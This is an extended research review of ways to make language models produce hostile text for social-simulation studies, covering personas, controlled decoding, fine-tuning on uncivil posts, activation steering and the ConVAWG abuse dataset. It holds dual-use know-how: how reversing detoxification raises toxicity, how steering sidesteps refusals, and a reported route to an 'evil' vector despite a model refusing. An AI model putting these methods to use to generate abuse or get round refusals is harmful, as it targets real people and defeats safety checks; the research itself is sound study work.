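In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models imitate a person more accurately when given thirty of that person's old posts, which contain far more information than a label. They selected 1,186 users who had each written at least 50 tweets from a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election. A model playing each user replied to the same tweets that the user had replied to. The comparison covered 3,893 replies and six models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, a large and a small model from Mistral, and a large and a small model from DeepSeek.

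In one condition the model received only the user's political leaning, a number from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). The researchers calculated it by averaging a classifier's labels for the user's tweets. In the other condition the model received the user's name, bio and 30 past tweets, but not the leaning. Neither prompt mentioned toxicity.

About 5% of the real replies had a Perspective score above 0.6. When given only the user's political leaning, all six models exceeded that score less often than the human users did. They became more toxic when given the user's bio and past tweets, and both Google models then exceeded the human rate. Political identity alone was therefore a weak control over both hostility and political position. Only about 45% of the large DeepSeek model's replies on behalf of Republican users took a Republican position, compared with 95% when it was given their past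 tweets.

A higher rate overall doesn't show whether the model exaggerated each individual, because some people are much ruder than others. Nudo and colleagues therefore compared each generated reply with the 30 tweets in its own prompt:

P(t) = (1/M) × the sum over all j of 1(r_j ≤ t)

Here t is the reply's toxicity score, M is the number of reference tweets (30) and r_j is the toxicity score of the jth tweet. The term 1(r_j ≤ t) equals 1 if that tweet is no more toxic than the reply and 0 otherwise, so P(t) is the share of the user's tweets that are no more toxic than the reply. A reply at least as toxic as 27 of the 30 tweets scores 27/30, or 0.9.

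One such reply proves nothing, since people sometimes write something ruder than usual. But if the replies were faithful imitations, each would be like a thirty-first tweet drawn at random from the same person. It would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so over many replies P(t) would spread evenly from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5, with about one reply in 31 at the top.

For nearly all the models, the typical value was above 0.5. The Google models' values were spread fairly evenly except for a sharp peak at 1, where the reply was at least as toxic as anything in the prompt. The Mistral models' values formed a hump, which is also unrealistic because real people produce their mildest and harshest tweets more often than a hump-shaped distribution implies.

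The percentile measures how a reply's toxicity score ranks among the user's own tweets, but not how far it is from their scores. If a polite user's 30 tweets all scored below 0.05, a reply at 0.06 would get the maximum P(t) of 1 and still be harmless. A model can therefore overshoot on this measure without producing clearly toxic replies more often than people do.

The generated replies also exaggerated politics and style. Nearly half of the real replies (48%) took no side, compared with 7.5% of those the large DeepSeek model wrote from past tweets. The model also used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did. In one example, Gemma replied "Exactly!" to a tweet criticising voters who opposed Joe Biden, then called Biden a menace. The reply expressed the user's politics well enough but missed the point of the tweet.

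### Explanations for the overshoot

Nudo and colleagues argue that the exaggeration comes from training. They reason that slogans, party labels and polarising phrases predict the words around them well, so models learn to give them extra weight and then overproduce them. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete, because a model trained to predict text is penalised for giving slogans too high a probability as well as too low a one. Prediction alone should therefore push the model towards their real frequency.

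Later training to follow instructions may matter more. The prompt told the model to write according to the user's profile, and an instruction-tuned model may take that as a request to display the profile in every reply. Real users don't set out to display their political identity every time they answer a tweet. Giving the same 30 tweets to base models would help separate these explanations. If the base models' percentiles averaged 0.5, the instructions or the later training would be the likely cause.

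*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more toxic inputs generally led to more toxic outputs, and that instruction-tuned versions of the models produced less toxicity. The link between input and output toxicity can explain why Nudo and colleagues found more toxicity with tweets in the prompt than without them, but it can't by itself explain replies that were more toxic than the tweets.

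The comparison may also be unfair to the models, because the generated texts were all replies to political tweets, while the reference tweets were whatever the user had posted about the election. "F*** You Biden" (2026) cites research on Twitter in 2020 in which accounts from both US parties tended to be more toxic in replies to the other side than in replies to their own. Real replies might therefore average above 0.5 as well. Nudo and colleagues had the real replies but did not report their percentiles, which would have been the most useful check on the result.

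Some of the extra toxicity may be a by-product of the extra partisanship. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral posts were toxic. When given past tweets, Gemma wrote neutral replies only 18% of the time. If 4% of neutral replies and 20% of partisan ones were toxic, moving from the human mix of neutral and partisan replies to Gemma's would raise the toxic share by about 40%, even if Gemma's replies of each type were no more toxic than people's. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies label posts differently.

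Including only political tweets in the prompt probably adds to the caricature. A user who posts mostly about gardening but sometimes argues about the election appears only as someone who argues about the election. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that full tweet histories might have given different results, but say they used political tweets because they wanted to simulate political debate.

Classifier bias might also explain the overshoot. Perspective scored both the human and the generated replies, so bias would create a false overshoot only if the generated replies contained more of whatever Perspective overrates, such as political insults that readers consider tame. The study can't exclude this because no human raters checked the scores. Brevity is a less convincing explanation. The prompt limited replies to 100 characters, and the Google models wrote some of the shortest, but their replies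 were also short when the prompt gave them only a political leaning, and few of those were toxic.

The past tweets clearly made the models more toxic, and the finding that the Google models exceeded the human rate is hard to dismiss. It is less certain that models in general exaggerate the hostility of the people they imitate. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data varied in toxicity but leaned towards a neutral style. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) still lists difficulty in reproducing toxic behaviour among the limitations of such simulations.

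### Trolls and facilitators

A role specifies what someone does in a discussion, such as disrupting it or keeping the peace, but little about who they are. In *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) used roles to create hostile discussions in which every participant was a model. Their software, SynDisco, is meant for testing model facilitators, which join a discussion and try to keep it civil. The aim is to find a facilitator's faults cheaply before trying it on people.

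Each participant received one of 30 social and demographic backgrounds written by GPT-4, and the role of neutral user, troll or community-minded member. Participants were also told to let repeated toxic posts influence their behaviour. To imitate the way two people get into an argument, after the first two turns the software had a 40% chance of giving the next turn to whoever had spoken before the latest speaker. Otherwise, it chose another participant at random.

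The first experiments used three open-weight models, with another model rating toxicity from 1 to 5. Trolls made the other participants more toxic, but the effect shrank when the researchers removed the instruction to react. The models' tendency to continue the pattern of earlier comments was therefore not enough to produce the full effect. Tsirmpas and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models need special instructions to produce toxic discussions.

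The researchers also ran ablations, in which they removed one component at a time to see what it contributed. These used only one model, Qwen, and eight discussions per version, and the outcome was diversity instead of toxicity:

diversity = 1 − the average overlap in wording between pairs of comments

A low score means participants repeat one another. A score near 1 can also be a bad sign, because people in a real argument tend to pick up each other's terms. Without the backgrounds, most discussions scored exactly 1, which suggests that participants had stopped responding to one another. Removing the roles or the special instructions also made the discussions less like human ones. The backgrounds seem to have improved interaction, but the ablations don't show that they made participants more hostile.

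Facilitators reduced toxicity, which averaged about 2.16 out of 5 in unmoderated discussions. The initial reduction was between 0.23 and 0.46 points, depending on the facilitators' instructions. The simplest instruction, little more than to keep things civil, lowered toxicity by 0.43. Two detailed strategies based on guidelines for human facilitators started with smaller reductions (0.28 and 0.23), but these grew by about 0.02 with each turn.

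In an April 2026 revision, Tsirmpas and colleagues tested six models, measured toxicity with Perspective scores, and started the discussions with comments from real arguments that had escalated. Toxicity averaged 0.184 without a facilitator and was 0.030 to 0.040 (16 to 22%) lower with one. The discussions were less hostile than intended, since only the 8-billion-parameter Llama clearly grew more toxic as they went on.

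The facilitators probably did not persuade anyone. They spoke at almost every opportunity, despite instructions to speak only when necessary, and participants saw only the last three comments before writing. Those three would usually be two polite comments from the facilitator and one from another user. That alone could make the next comment milder, because models tend to continue the tone of the text they are given. Replacing the facilitator's messages with polite remarks unrelated to the argument would test this.

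The detailed strategies were also no better than the simple instruction at changing the next comment from the user the facilitator had addressed. The simulated users were unusually tolerant of interruptions, so people might respond worse. Tsirmpas and colleagues cite evidence that people become irritated and more toxic after repeated, unnecessary interventions, and they recommend using their results only to decide what to test with human participants.

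### Naturalness and precision

Example posts can make generated text more natural in ways that would be tedious to specify. With past tweets in the prompt, most of the models in Nudo and colleagues' study came closer to the variety of human vocabulary. They also followed the platform's conventions more closely, such as mentioning other accounts. Among replies that a classifier labelled as Democratic, 98% of the human ones mentioned another account. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share was 5% when the prompt gave only a political leaning and 74% when it included the tweets. But the share of these Gemini replies with an emoji rose from 15% to 32%, further from the human figure of 13%.

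The loss of precision matters more to anyone who needs a particular degree of hostility. A persona doesn't specify a level, so calibration error can't be calculated. The same description can also have very different effects, as the ratios for Hunyuan and DeepSeek show. And if a researcher replaces a mild persona with a harsh one, the politics, vocabulary and choice of target may all change along with the hostility. An experiment on how readers respond to rudeness would then also measure their responses to those other changes.

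Selecting the examples by toxicity could recover some of this control. A researcher could give the model one user's mildest tweets in one condition and the same user's harshest in another, keeping the topics as similar as possible. The researcher would still need to measure the toxicity of the replies, because the model may turn moderately rude examples into very rude replies.

Direct and indirect control can also be combined. In the simulated forum of *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, each user's description states their interests, other traits and propensity for toxicity. The propensity is "moderately" for 5% of users and some form of "no" for the rest. This fixes how many users may become hostile, but how hostile a "moderately" toxic user is still depends on the model.

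## Steering the model's internals, decoding and training

Models often refuse or soften requests for hostile text, which limits what prompts, personas and example posts can achieve. Researchers can instead change how the model produces text. They can adjust the probabilities of possible next words as the model writes (controlled decoding), train the model further on hostile text (fine-tuning), or add a chosen set of numbers to its internal state (activation steering). None of these methods depends on the model complying with a request for hostility, but most require access that a chatbot's users don't have.

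### Changing the probabilities of the next word

At each step, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that picks a word from those probabilities. (Models actually work with tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.) In controlled decoding, a second model or a classifier adjusts the probabilities before the pick. In a simple version, the classifier gives each candidate word a toxicity score, and a program calculates

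new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × toxicity)

Here exp is the exponential function, and λ sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a model has written "Whoever designed this cycle lane is" and has three candidates for the next word:

| Next word | Toxicity | Original probability | With λ = −2 | With λ = 2 |
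|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistaken | 0.0 | 60% | 77% | 34% |
| hopeless | 0.3 | 30% | 21% | 31% |
| stupid | 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 35% |

The last two columns differ only in the sign of λ. Making a model less toxic requires a way to identify which words are more toxic, and the same information can be used to make the model more toxic. Research on reducing toxicity, or detoxification, therefore also shows how to increase it.

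Much of that research builds on the 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, took from web pages. They had GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, complete each opening 25 times, and counted a completion as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. Nearly half of the non-toxic openings produced at least one toxic completion. The researchers then tried several remedies:

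| Change to GPT-2 | At least one toxic completion, non-toxic openings | Same, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| A "non-toxic" label before the text, learned in extra training | 44% | 84% |
| A ban on listed offensive words | 43% | 81% |
| Higher scores for words typical of non-toxic text | 39% | 80% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |
| More training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| More training on toxic text | 77% | 96% |

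PPLM, short for "plug and play language model", uses a toxicity classifier to slightly adjust the model's internal state as it writes. It has the best figures, but they probably overstate its performance, because the researchers drew only ten completions per opening from PPLM, giving it fewer chances to fail than the other methods. It also took 14 seconds per completion, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone.

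The last row of the table shows reversal directly. Gehman and colleagues used the same training procedure with toxic text in place of non-toxic text, and toxicity rose. Some remedies are harder to reverse. For example, reversing a ban on offensive words would mean requiring the model to use them, which would produce swearing but little argument.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports cutting toxicity about eightfold in small models from Google and Meta, with little loss of general ability.

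#### Decoding towards a target

Reaching a particular level of toxicity is harder than simply raising or lowering it. Trusca and Allein (2025), in *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding*, tried to do this with three open models, which restated sentences from Reddit as different readers might understand them. After each word, their program compares the toxicity of the text so far with a target score. It favours toxic words if the text is below the target and penalises them if it is above.

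The control seems to have been weak. For LLaMA 7B, the correlation between the toxicity of generated and human-written interpretations rose from 0.41 to 0.43, far less than the variation between runs. The full method also relaxes the adjustment for more toxic sentences, because people's interpretations of those vary more. For one of the paper's examples, with a toxicity score of 0.47, the adjustment would raise the odds of even the most toxic word by only about 2% relative to a harmless one. Trusca and Allein don't report how far the results were from their targets.

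A classifier that scores each candidate word separately also pushes the model towards rude words rather than contempt. The earlier example about members of a faith who are "pleasant enough" but should not teach children contains no word that such a classifier would favour.

An alternative avoids scoring words. It runs the model with one prompt that encourages civil writing (the expert) and another that encourages toxic writing (the anti-expert), then combines their scores for each candidate word:

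new score = base score + α × (expert score − anti-expert score)

A word that is much more likely in the toxic version gets a lower score, even if it is harmless by itself. Swapping the expert and anti-expert would raise its score instead.

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with six others on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how closely each matched the toxicity of answers that individual users had preferred. Expert and anti-expert decoding reduced the average error by 29%, classifier-guided decoding by 34% and activation steering by 35%. A prompt with safety guidance and examples did best, at 47%, but much of its gain came from making text milder for everyone. This works when people prefer mild answers, but doesn't help a researcher who wants a comment at toxicity level 3 out of 5. Diaconescu and colleagues tested only reductions in toxicity, and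 they warn that people could use the same controls to amplify abuse.

### Training on uncivil text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen collection of text. This changes the model's parameters, so it writes in the style of that collection without examples in the prompt. If the collection is hostile, the model writes hostile text by default, without the user having to request it each time.

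Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on political posts from Twitter and Reddit, many of them uncivil. They took keywords from posts that they had kept out of the training data and asked the model to write a comment around them. They gave the same task to the ordinary model, with or without example posts. The figures below are average Perspective scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

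| Source of the comments | Reddit data | Twitter and Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.180 (0.140) | 0.187 (0.164) |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.210 (0.160) | 0.176 (0.153) |
| Ordinary model with example posts | 0.064 (0.064) | 0.073 (0.090) |

Fine-tuning brought the average close to the human average and also restored the spread, which matters because online discussions contain both polite and very rude comments. The prompted model's comments were nearly all mild, and Churina and Jaidka describe some as long, overly polite and robotic.

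Churina and Jaidka's comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning over a neutral prompt. Their example prompt tells the model to be respectful and avoid swearing, and the polite, robotic comments came from prompts that asked for politeness. These instructions would explain why their result differs from that of Nudo and colleagues, whose prompts never mentioned tone and who found that including past tweets made models more toxic.

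The fine-tuned model reproduced the rudeness of human arguments better than their exchange of agreement and disagreement. In a small sample, human arguments contained 12 expressions of agreement and 12 of disagreement, while the model's contained four of each.

Fine-tuning is a clumsy way to produce different levels of hostility because a model learns the typical level in its training data. Five levels require either five datasets, one for each level, or copies of the model saved at different points in training. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used the amount of training to control the intensity of emotions. With either method, the model also learns the topics, spelling and opinions of the people who wrote the training data.

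### Activation steering

As a model processes text, each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, often thousands long. These lists are the model's internal state, or activations. Activation steering is based on the hypothesis that a trait such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. If so, moving the activations in that direction while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

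To find the direction, a researcher runs pairs of toxic and clean texts through the model and averages the differences between their internal states:

v = (1/N) × the sum over all pairs of (h for the toxic text − h for the clean text)

Here h is an internal state, N is the number of pairs and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, a program replaces each chosen state with

h' = h + αv

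The number α sets the strength. A positive α moves the state towards toxic text and a negative α moves it towards clean text.

Suppose that an internal state had only two numbers. Two toxic comments produce the states (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two clean comments produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Now the model is writing a new comment and its state is (2, 1). With α = 0.5, the program changes the state to (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3). With α = 1, it becomes (5, 5), close to the average for toxic comments. With α = −0.5, it becomes (0.5, −1), further from that average than before.

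The later layers then continue from the altered state. The model has received no instruction to be hostile that it could refuse, but it may still refuse if it detects that the text is becoming hostile.

The example also shows two likely faults of steering. First, the vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of texts. If the second number also represented informal spelling, steering towards toxicity would make the spelling more informal too. (Individual numbers in a real model rarely have such a clear meaning.) Second, α = 10 would move the state to (32, 41), far from any state that ordinary text produces. The later layers were never trained to process such states, so the output may be nonsense.

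The strength α is not a level of hostility, so a researcher has to calibrate it, just like the wording of a prompt.

### ConVAWG

Abuse within a relationship often develops over months, through messages that would look harmless on their own. Researchers cannot get nearly all real examples because of privacy and legal restrictions. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated fictional ones in *ConVAWG*, the fullest published use of steering to write hostile text at graded strengths. The dataset contains 6,171 dialogues ("dialogue events") across 200 scenarios of violence against women and girls. In British prosecution policy, that category includes stalking and coercive control as well as physical violence.

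OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first writes profiles of a victim and a perpetrator and an outline of the case. To keep these realistic, the researchers supply official crime definitions, national statistics on victims, and cases from 410 public reviews of domestic homicides. GPT-5.2 then expands the outline into dated events, each with an escalation level:

- 0: normal interaction
- 1: emerging control
- 2: manipulation and monitoring
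- 3: coercive intimidation
- 4: severe threats or violence

The level can fall after a severe event, because real perpetrators often apologise and behave well for a while. GPT-5.2 then writes about 15 messages per dialogue. Offline events appear only in the texts people send about them before, during or afterwards.

In the last step, steering, the software selects some of the perpetrator's messages that a model has labelled as accusations, demands, threats, surveillance or similar acts. A steered model rewrites these at low, medium or high strength, depending on the escalation level of the event. The victim's messages and the perpetrator's ordinary messages stay unchanged. Steering requires access to the model's internal states, which rules out GPT-5.2. Lyu and colleagues withhold the steered model's identity and settings.

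Choosing which messages to steer matters as much as the steering itself. Applying the same strength to every message would put threats into conversations about shopping. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found a similar problem in detoxification, where steering every input equally damaged text that didn't need it. Adjusting the strength to the context gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and keeping the model generally useful.

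#### The effect of steering

In a test, steering raised the mean Detoxify score, used here to measure explicit toxicity, from 0.038 to 0.144. Overall quality changed little on a scale of 1 to 5, with average ratings from three model judges going from 4.54 to 4.62, from 4.75 to 4.83, and from 4.97 to 4.96.

It is harder to judge whether the three strengths produce three distinct levels of toxicity, because the published averages cover whole dialogues, most of which consist of unrewritten messages, and the calibration results for each strength were withheld. Readers can confirm that the control turns toxicity on, but they can't calculate its calibration error.

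Prompting could also produce similar toxicity scores. On 50 matched scenarios, the complete ConVAWG system averaged 0.17, while two other dialogue systems, which used a Qwen model without steering, averaged 0.15. GPT-5.2 with a direct prompt averaged 0.08. One benefit of steering may therefore be to compensate for GPT-5.2, which writes good dialogue but mild abuse.

#### The evidence on realism

Lyu and colleagues recruited six women through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to rate the dialogues. One rating, toxicity realism, measured whether abuse appeared at plausible moments and developed believably, regardless of its severity. The full dataset averaged 4.57 out of 5 on this rating.

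For ten scenarios, the women also rated dialogues that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.2 wrote from direct prompts. ConVAWG and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both scored 4.40 for toxicity realism, and GPT-5.2 scored 4.10. ConVAWG scored higher than both models on coherence and fidelity to the type of crime, probably because of its detailed planning. The human ratings give little reason to think that steering made the abuse more believable than a good prompt would have.

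All this evidence on quality consists of ratings. Nobody compared the dialogues with messages that real victims had received, so a high score means only that a dialogue matched a rater's idea of abuse. Two other tests offer limited support for the dialogues' realism. A classifier trained to detect manipulation in film dialogue flagged 37% of ConVAWG conversations at escalation level 0, 94% at level 2 and all of those at level 4. It therefore detected the escalation, but it had learned from fiction rather than real abuse. The best model trained on ConVAWG scored 0.643 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at predicting which real discussions among Wikipedia editors would turn into personal attacks.

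Another reason for caution is that the steering vector came from toxic and clean comments on news sites, where strangers insult each other in public. A controlling partner may write "Send me a photo so I know where you are", which is menacing but contains no insult. In the paper's main example, before rewriting, the perpetrator gives the exact time he saw the victim online and warns her not to lie. In the rewritten message, he does neither, but complains that she is ignoring him and orders her to reply. The style is more abrupt, but the surveillance is arguably less threatening.

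#### Release conditions

Researchers who want the dataset must accept a data-use agreement that limits them to non-commercial research. It forbids harassment, profiling real people, training systems mainly meant to generate abuse, and applying the data to real cases. Lyu and colleagues can revoke the access of anyone who breaks these terms. They published the prompts for planning and writing the dialogues but withheld the steering vectors, their settings and the prompts for adding toxicity. They may share the withheld material in response to a justified request.

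These conditions restrict access to a tested tool for generating abusive text, but they can't keep the underlying method secret because other papers describe it and open-weight models are widely available.

### Steering compared with prompting

Activation steering appeals to researchers because α can change smoothly, while the wording of a prompt cannot. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether this gives better control of emotions, including anger. They used four open-weight models and had GPT-4o judge the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, selected results were:

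| Method | Texts showing the requested emotion | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, medium intensity | 74.6% | 4.6 |
| Instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.6 |
| Example texts, medium intensity | 84.6% | 4.4 |
| Example texts, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.3 |
| Steering, weaker | 50.3% | 4.6 |
| Steering, stronger | 74.5% | 3.9 |

Prompting for more intensity raised the success rate by only about three percentage points, while stronger steering raised it by 24 points. But at the same success rate, steered text was less coherent than text from a simple instruction. A more aggressive form of steering reached a 92% success rate, but the text scored only 1.7 for coherence.

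The table shows how often the emotion appeared, which is not quite the same as how strong it was. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "strongly" reliably changed the perceived tone of prompted text. Steering allows finer adjustment, but prompting can also vary the degree of emotion.

The best evidence that people notice the effect of steering comes from Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at several strengths and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering strengthened the perceived emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) and almost absent for surprise (0.04), so a strength that works for one emotion may not work for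 another.

How well steering competes with prompting depends on the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. A model judge scored how clearly each behaviour appeared, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Deception, manipulation and similar faults | 71.3 | 69.4 |
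| Social types, such as pirates and athletes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge. General hostility is a disposition, so steering should work well for it. A hostile comment from a particular shopkeeper about a particular cycle lane also needs facts and a point of view, which are easier to supply in a prompt.

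Specific kinds of hostility may also be difficult to produce by steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested traits from broad to very specific on Gemma 2 9B. Steering with an average-difference vector scored 2.76 on a combined measure of success for the broadest traits but only 0.07 for the most specific, while prompting scored about 3.0 throughout. If hostility follows the same pattern, steering could make a comment generally angrier, but prompting would work better for quiet contempt towards the planners.

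Prompting and steering can also be combined, as in ConVAWG. A prompt can specify the speaker, target and argument, and steering can then adjust the tone. No one has tested whether this controls the level of hostility more accurately than either method alone.

### Incoherence and unintended changes

Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, most traits grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then weakened. Coherence and relevance to the question declined throughout. At very high strengths, the text became too broken to express any trait clearly.

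In the cycle-lane example, a user who increases α to get a harsher comment could therefore get a milder one, or a string of fragments that a classifier scores as toxic. Two very different values of α could also produce the same toxicity score, so calibration needs to measure coherence and relevance as well as toxicity.

Across Bas and Novak's trials, steered text averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text. Relevance averaged 44, compared with 79 and 82 for prompted text on two models. If these averages include the strongest settings, as the description suggests, they overstate the damage steering does at a well-chosen strength. Quality ratings stayed nearly stable in ConVAWG, which suggests that careful calibration and selective use can avoid much of this damage.

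Steering also makes texts more alike. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used it to generate toxic and otherwise undesirable responses, which became less diverse as the steering got stronger. A judge that scores one comment at a time would miss this, because a hundred comments might each be fluent and suitably hostile but repeat the same few insults.

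Automatic checks may miss other damage. Diallo and colleagues compared human ratings of text quality with a model's and found an average correlation of 0.78, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. A model's ratings can therefore match human ratings closely for one kind of steered text and poorly for another.

Traits the researcher did not choose may also change. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, anger increased toxicity, as expected, but also made models less likely to leak private information. Joy made them less aware of privacy and easier to mislead with false claims.

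*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) mapped the limits of steering for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness was one of the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B. Traits that the models already showed strongly, such as being goal-oriented, barely changed. Other traits resisted steering, and how many did so depended on the model.

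The researchers also steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits remained in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both were much weaker than when each was steered alone. Adding a vector for impoliteness and another for sarcasm therefore may not produce a comment that is both impolite and sarcastic.

Some of those 40 failures may have happened because the combined steering was too strong. Zeng and colleagues applied both vectors at full strength, which usually moves the model's internal state further than one vector would. They did not test random vectors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from a conflict between the traits. Their objection to the common picture of steering as a set of sliders is still convincing, because many steering vectors affect more than one trait and do not change the intended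 trait steadily over their whole range.

The study also found that a trait's resistance to steering may not be permanent. The usual method could not produce a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. The researchers obtained a working vector another way, although the model sometimes still detected that its reasoning was becoming harmful and returned to a safe answer. They chose not to release that vector or the examples used to make it.

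### Access to the model

Activation steering requires reading and changing the model's internal states while it runs, which in practice means having the weights (parameters) or working for the company that has them. Controlled decoding requires the scores of candidate words and control over which one the model writes next. Fine-tuning requires less access, because a company can offer it as a service without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

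A user without any of this access can still generate many comments and keep the one closest to the target. Diaconescu and colleagues tested two versions of this, which reduced the average error by 31% and 29%, about as much as some of the decoding methods.

These requirements also limit the evidence, because outside researchers can't steer the strongest commercial models, and most published tests use models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may not be easier to control. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues compared two sizes of the open-weight model OLMo 2, and the 7-billion-parameter version consistently gave better results under steering than the 32-billion-parameter one.

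## How closely hostile generated text resembles human text

A generated comment can match the requested level of hostility exactly and still not read like anything a person would write. Researchers test realism by asking people whether a person or a model wrote a text, or by using software to compare properties of generated and human text, such as word length, emotion and toxicity. The two methods can give different results. A polite, slightly wordy complaint about a cycle lane might fool any reader who saw it alone, but a thousand generated complaints without a single insult would look nothing like a real comment section.

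### Whether readers can tell

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people real Reddit conversations beside generated ones and asked them to pick the human one. The conversations came from 14 posts on everyday subjects such as food, health and sport. For each real comment, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o wrote a replacement of about the same length, after seeing the post and the generated comments so far. The usernames and the order of replies were identical in both versions, so only the wording differed. The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users but included no personas or example posts.

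The 203 participants mistook the generated conversation for the human one 39% of the time. They identified Llama's conversations correctly 56% of the time and GPT-4o's 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so participants did only slightly better than chance on Llama's conversations. Accuracy did not consistently improve with longer conversations, and it was close to chance for those with 16 comments.

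Of the 58 participants who chose correctly at least 80% of the time, more than four in five afterwards cited style as a clue, including formality, politeness and a lack of slang or profanity. About a fifth said the generated users lacked personality or agreed with each other too much. These participants may not have been unusually perceptive, though. If everyone had the same 61% chance of getting each of six pairs right, about 50 of the 203 would have done that well by luck.

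Nobody in this test read a hostile conversation. The cues suggest that a heated argument would be easier to judge, because politeness and a lack of profanity would stand out more.

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 participants judged whether posts were written by people or by models (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2), and were right only 42% of the time. But the human writers, like the models, were playing assigned personas, which probably made their posts sound less natural. Readers may do better when they can ask questions. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that people in live group chats could generally distinguish models from humans, although some models were still mistaken for humans.

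### Whether the language has the same properties

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human readers with a classifier. Nine open-weight models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics forum, each time imitating a particular user. The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies and tested it on replies that were not in the training data. An accuracy of 50% would mean that it could not distinguish the two.

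In the standard setup, where the prompt described the user's interests and style, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user made almost no difference, and fine-tuning made some models harder to detect but others easier. The researchers also generated 20 replies to each message and kept the one that a separate classifier considered most human. After all this optimisation, accuracy was still 70 to 80%.

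Text from base models was generally harder to detect than text from instruction-tuned ones, so training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to give its writing a recognisable style. Larger size did not make the text harder to detect, as Llama 3.1 70B did no better than much smaller models.

Pagan and colleagues trained another classifier on features that people can interpret, such as sentence length, emojis and Detoxify's toxicity score, to find out which ones distinguished the generated replies from human ones. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models. After optimisation, it became less important on Bluesky but rose into the top three on X and Reddit.

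This doesn't mean the gap in toxicity grew, because importance is relative. Toxicity would move up the ranking if better prompts corrected the emojis and hashtags but left the toxicity unchanged. Importance also doesn't show whether the generated replies were too mild or too harsh. Bouleimen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used considerably less toxic language than people, but Nudo and colleagues found that example posts can also make a model more toxic than the user.

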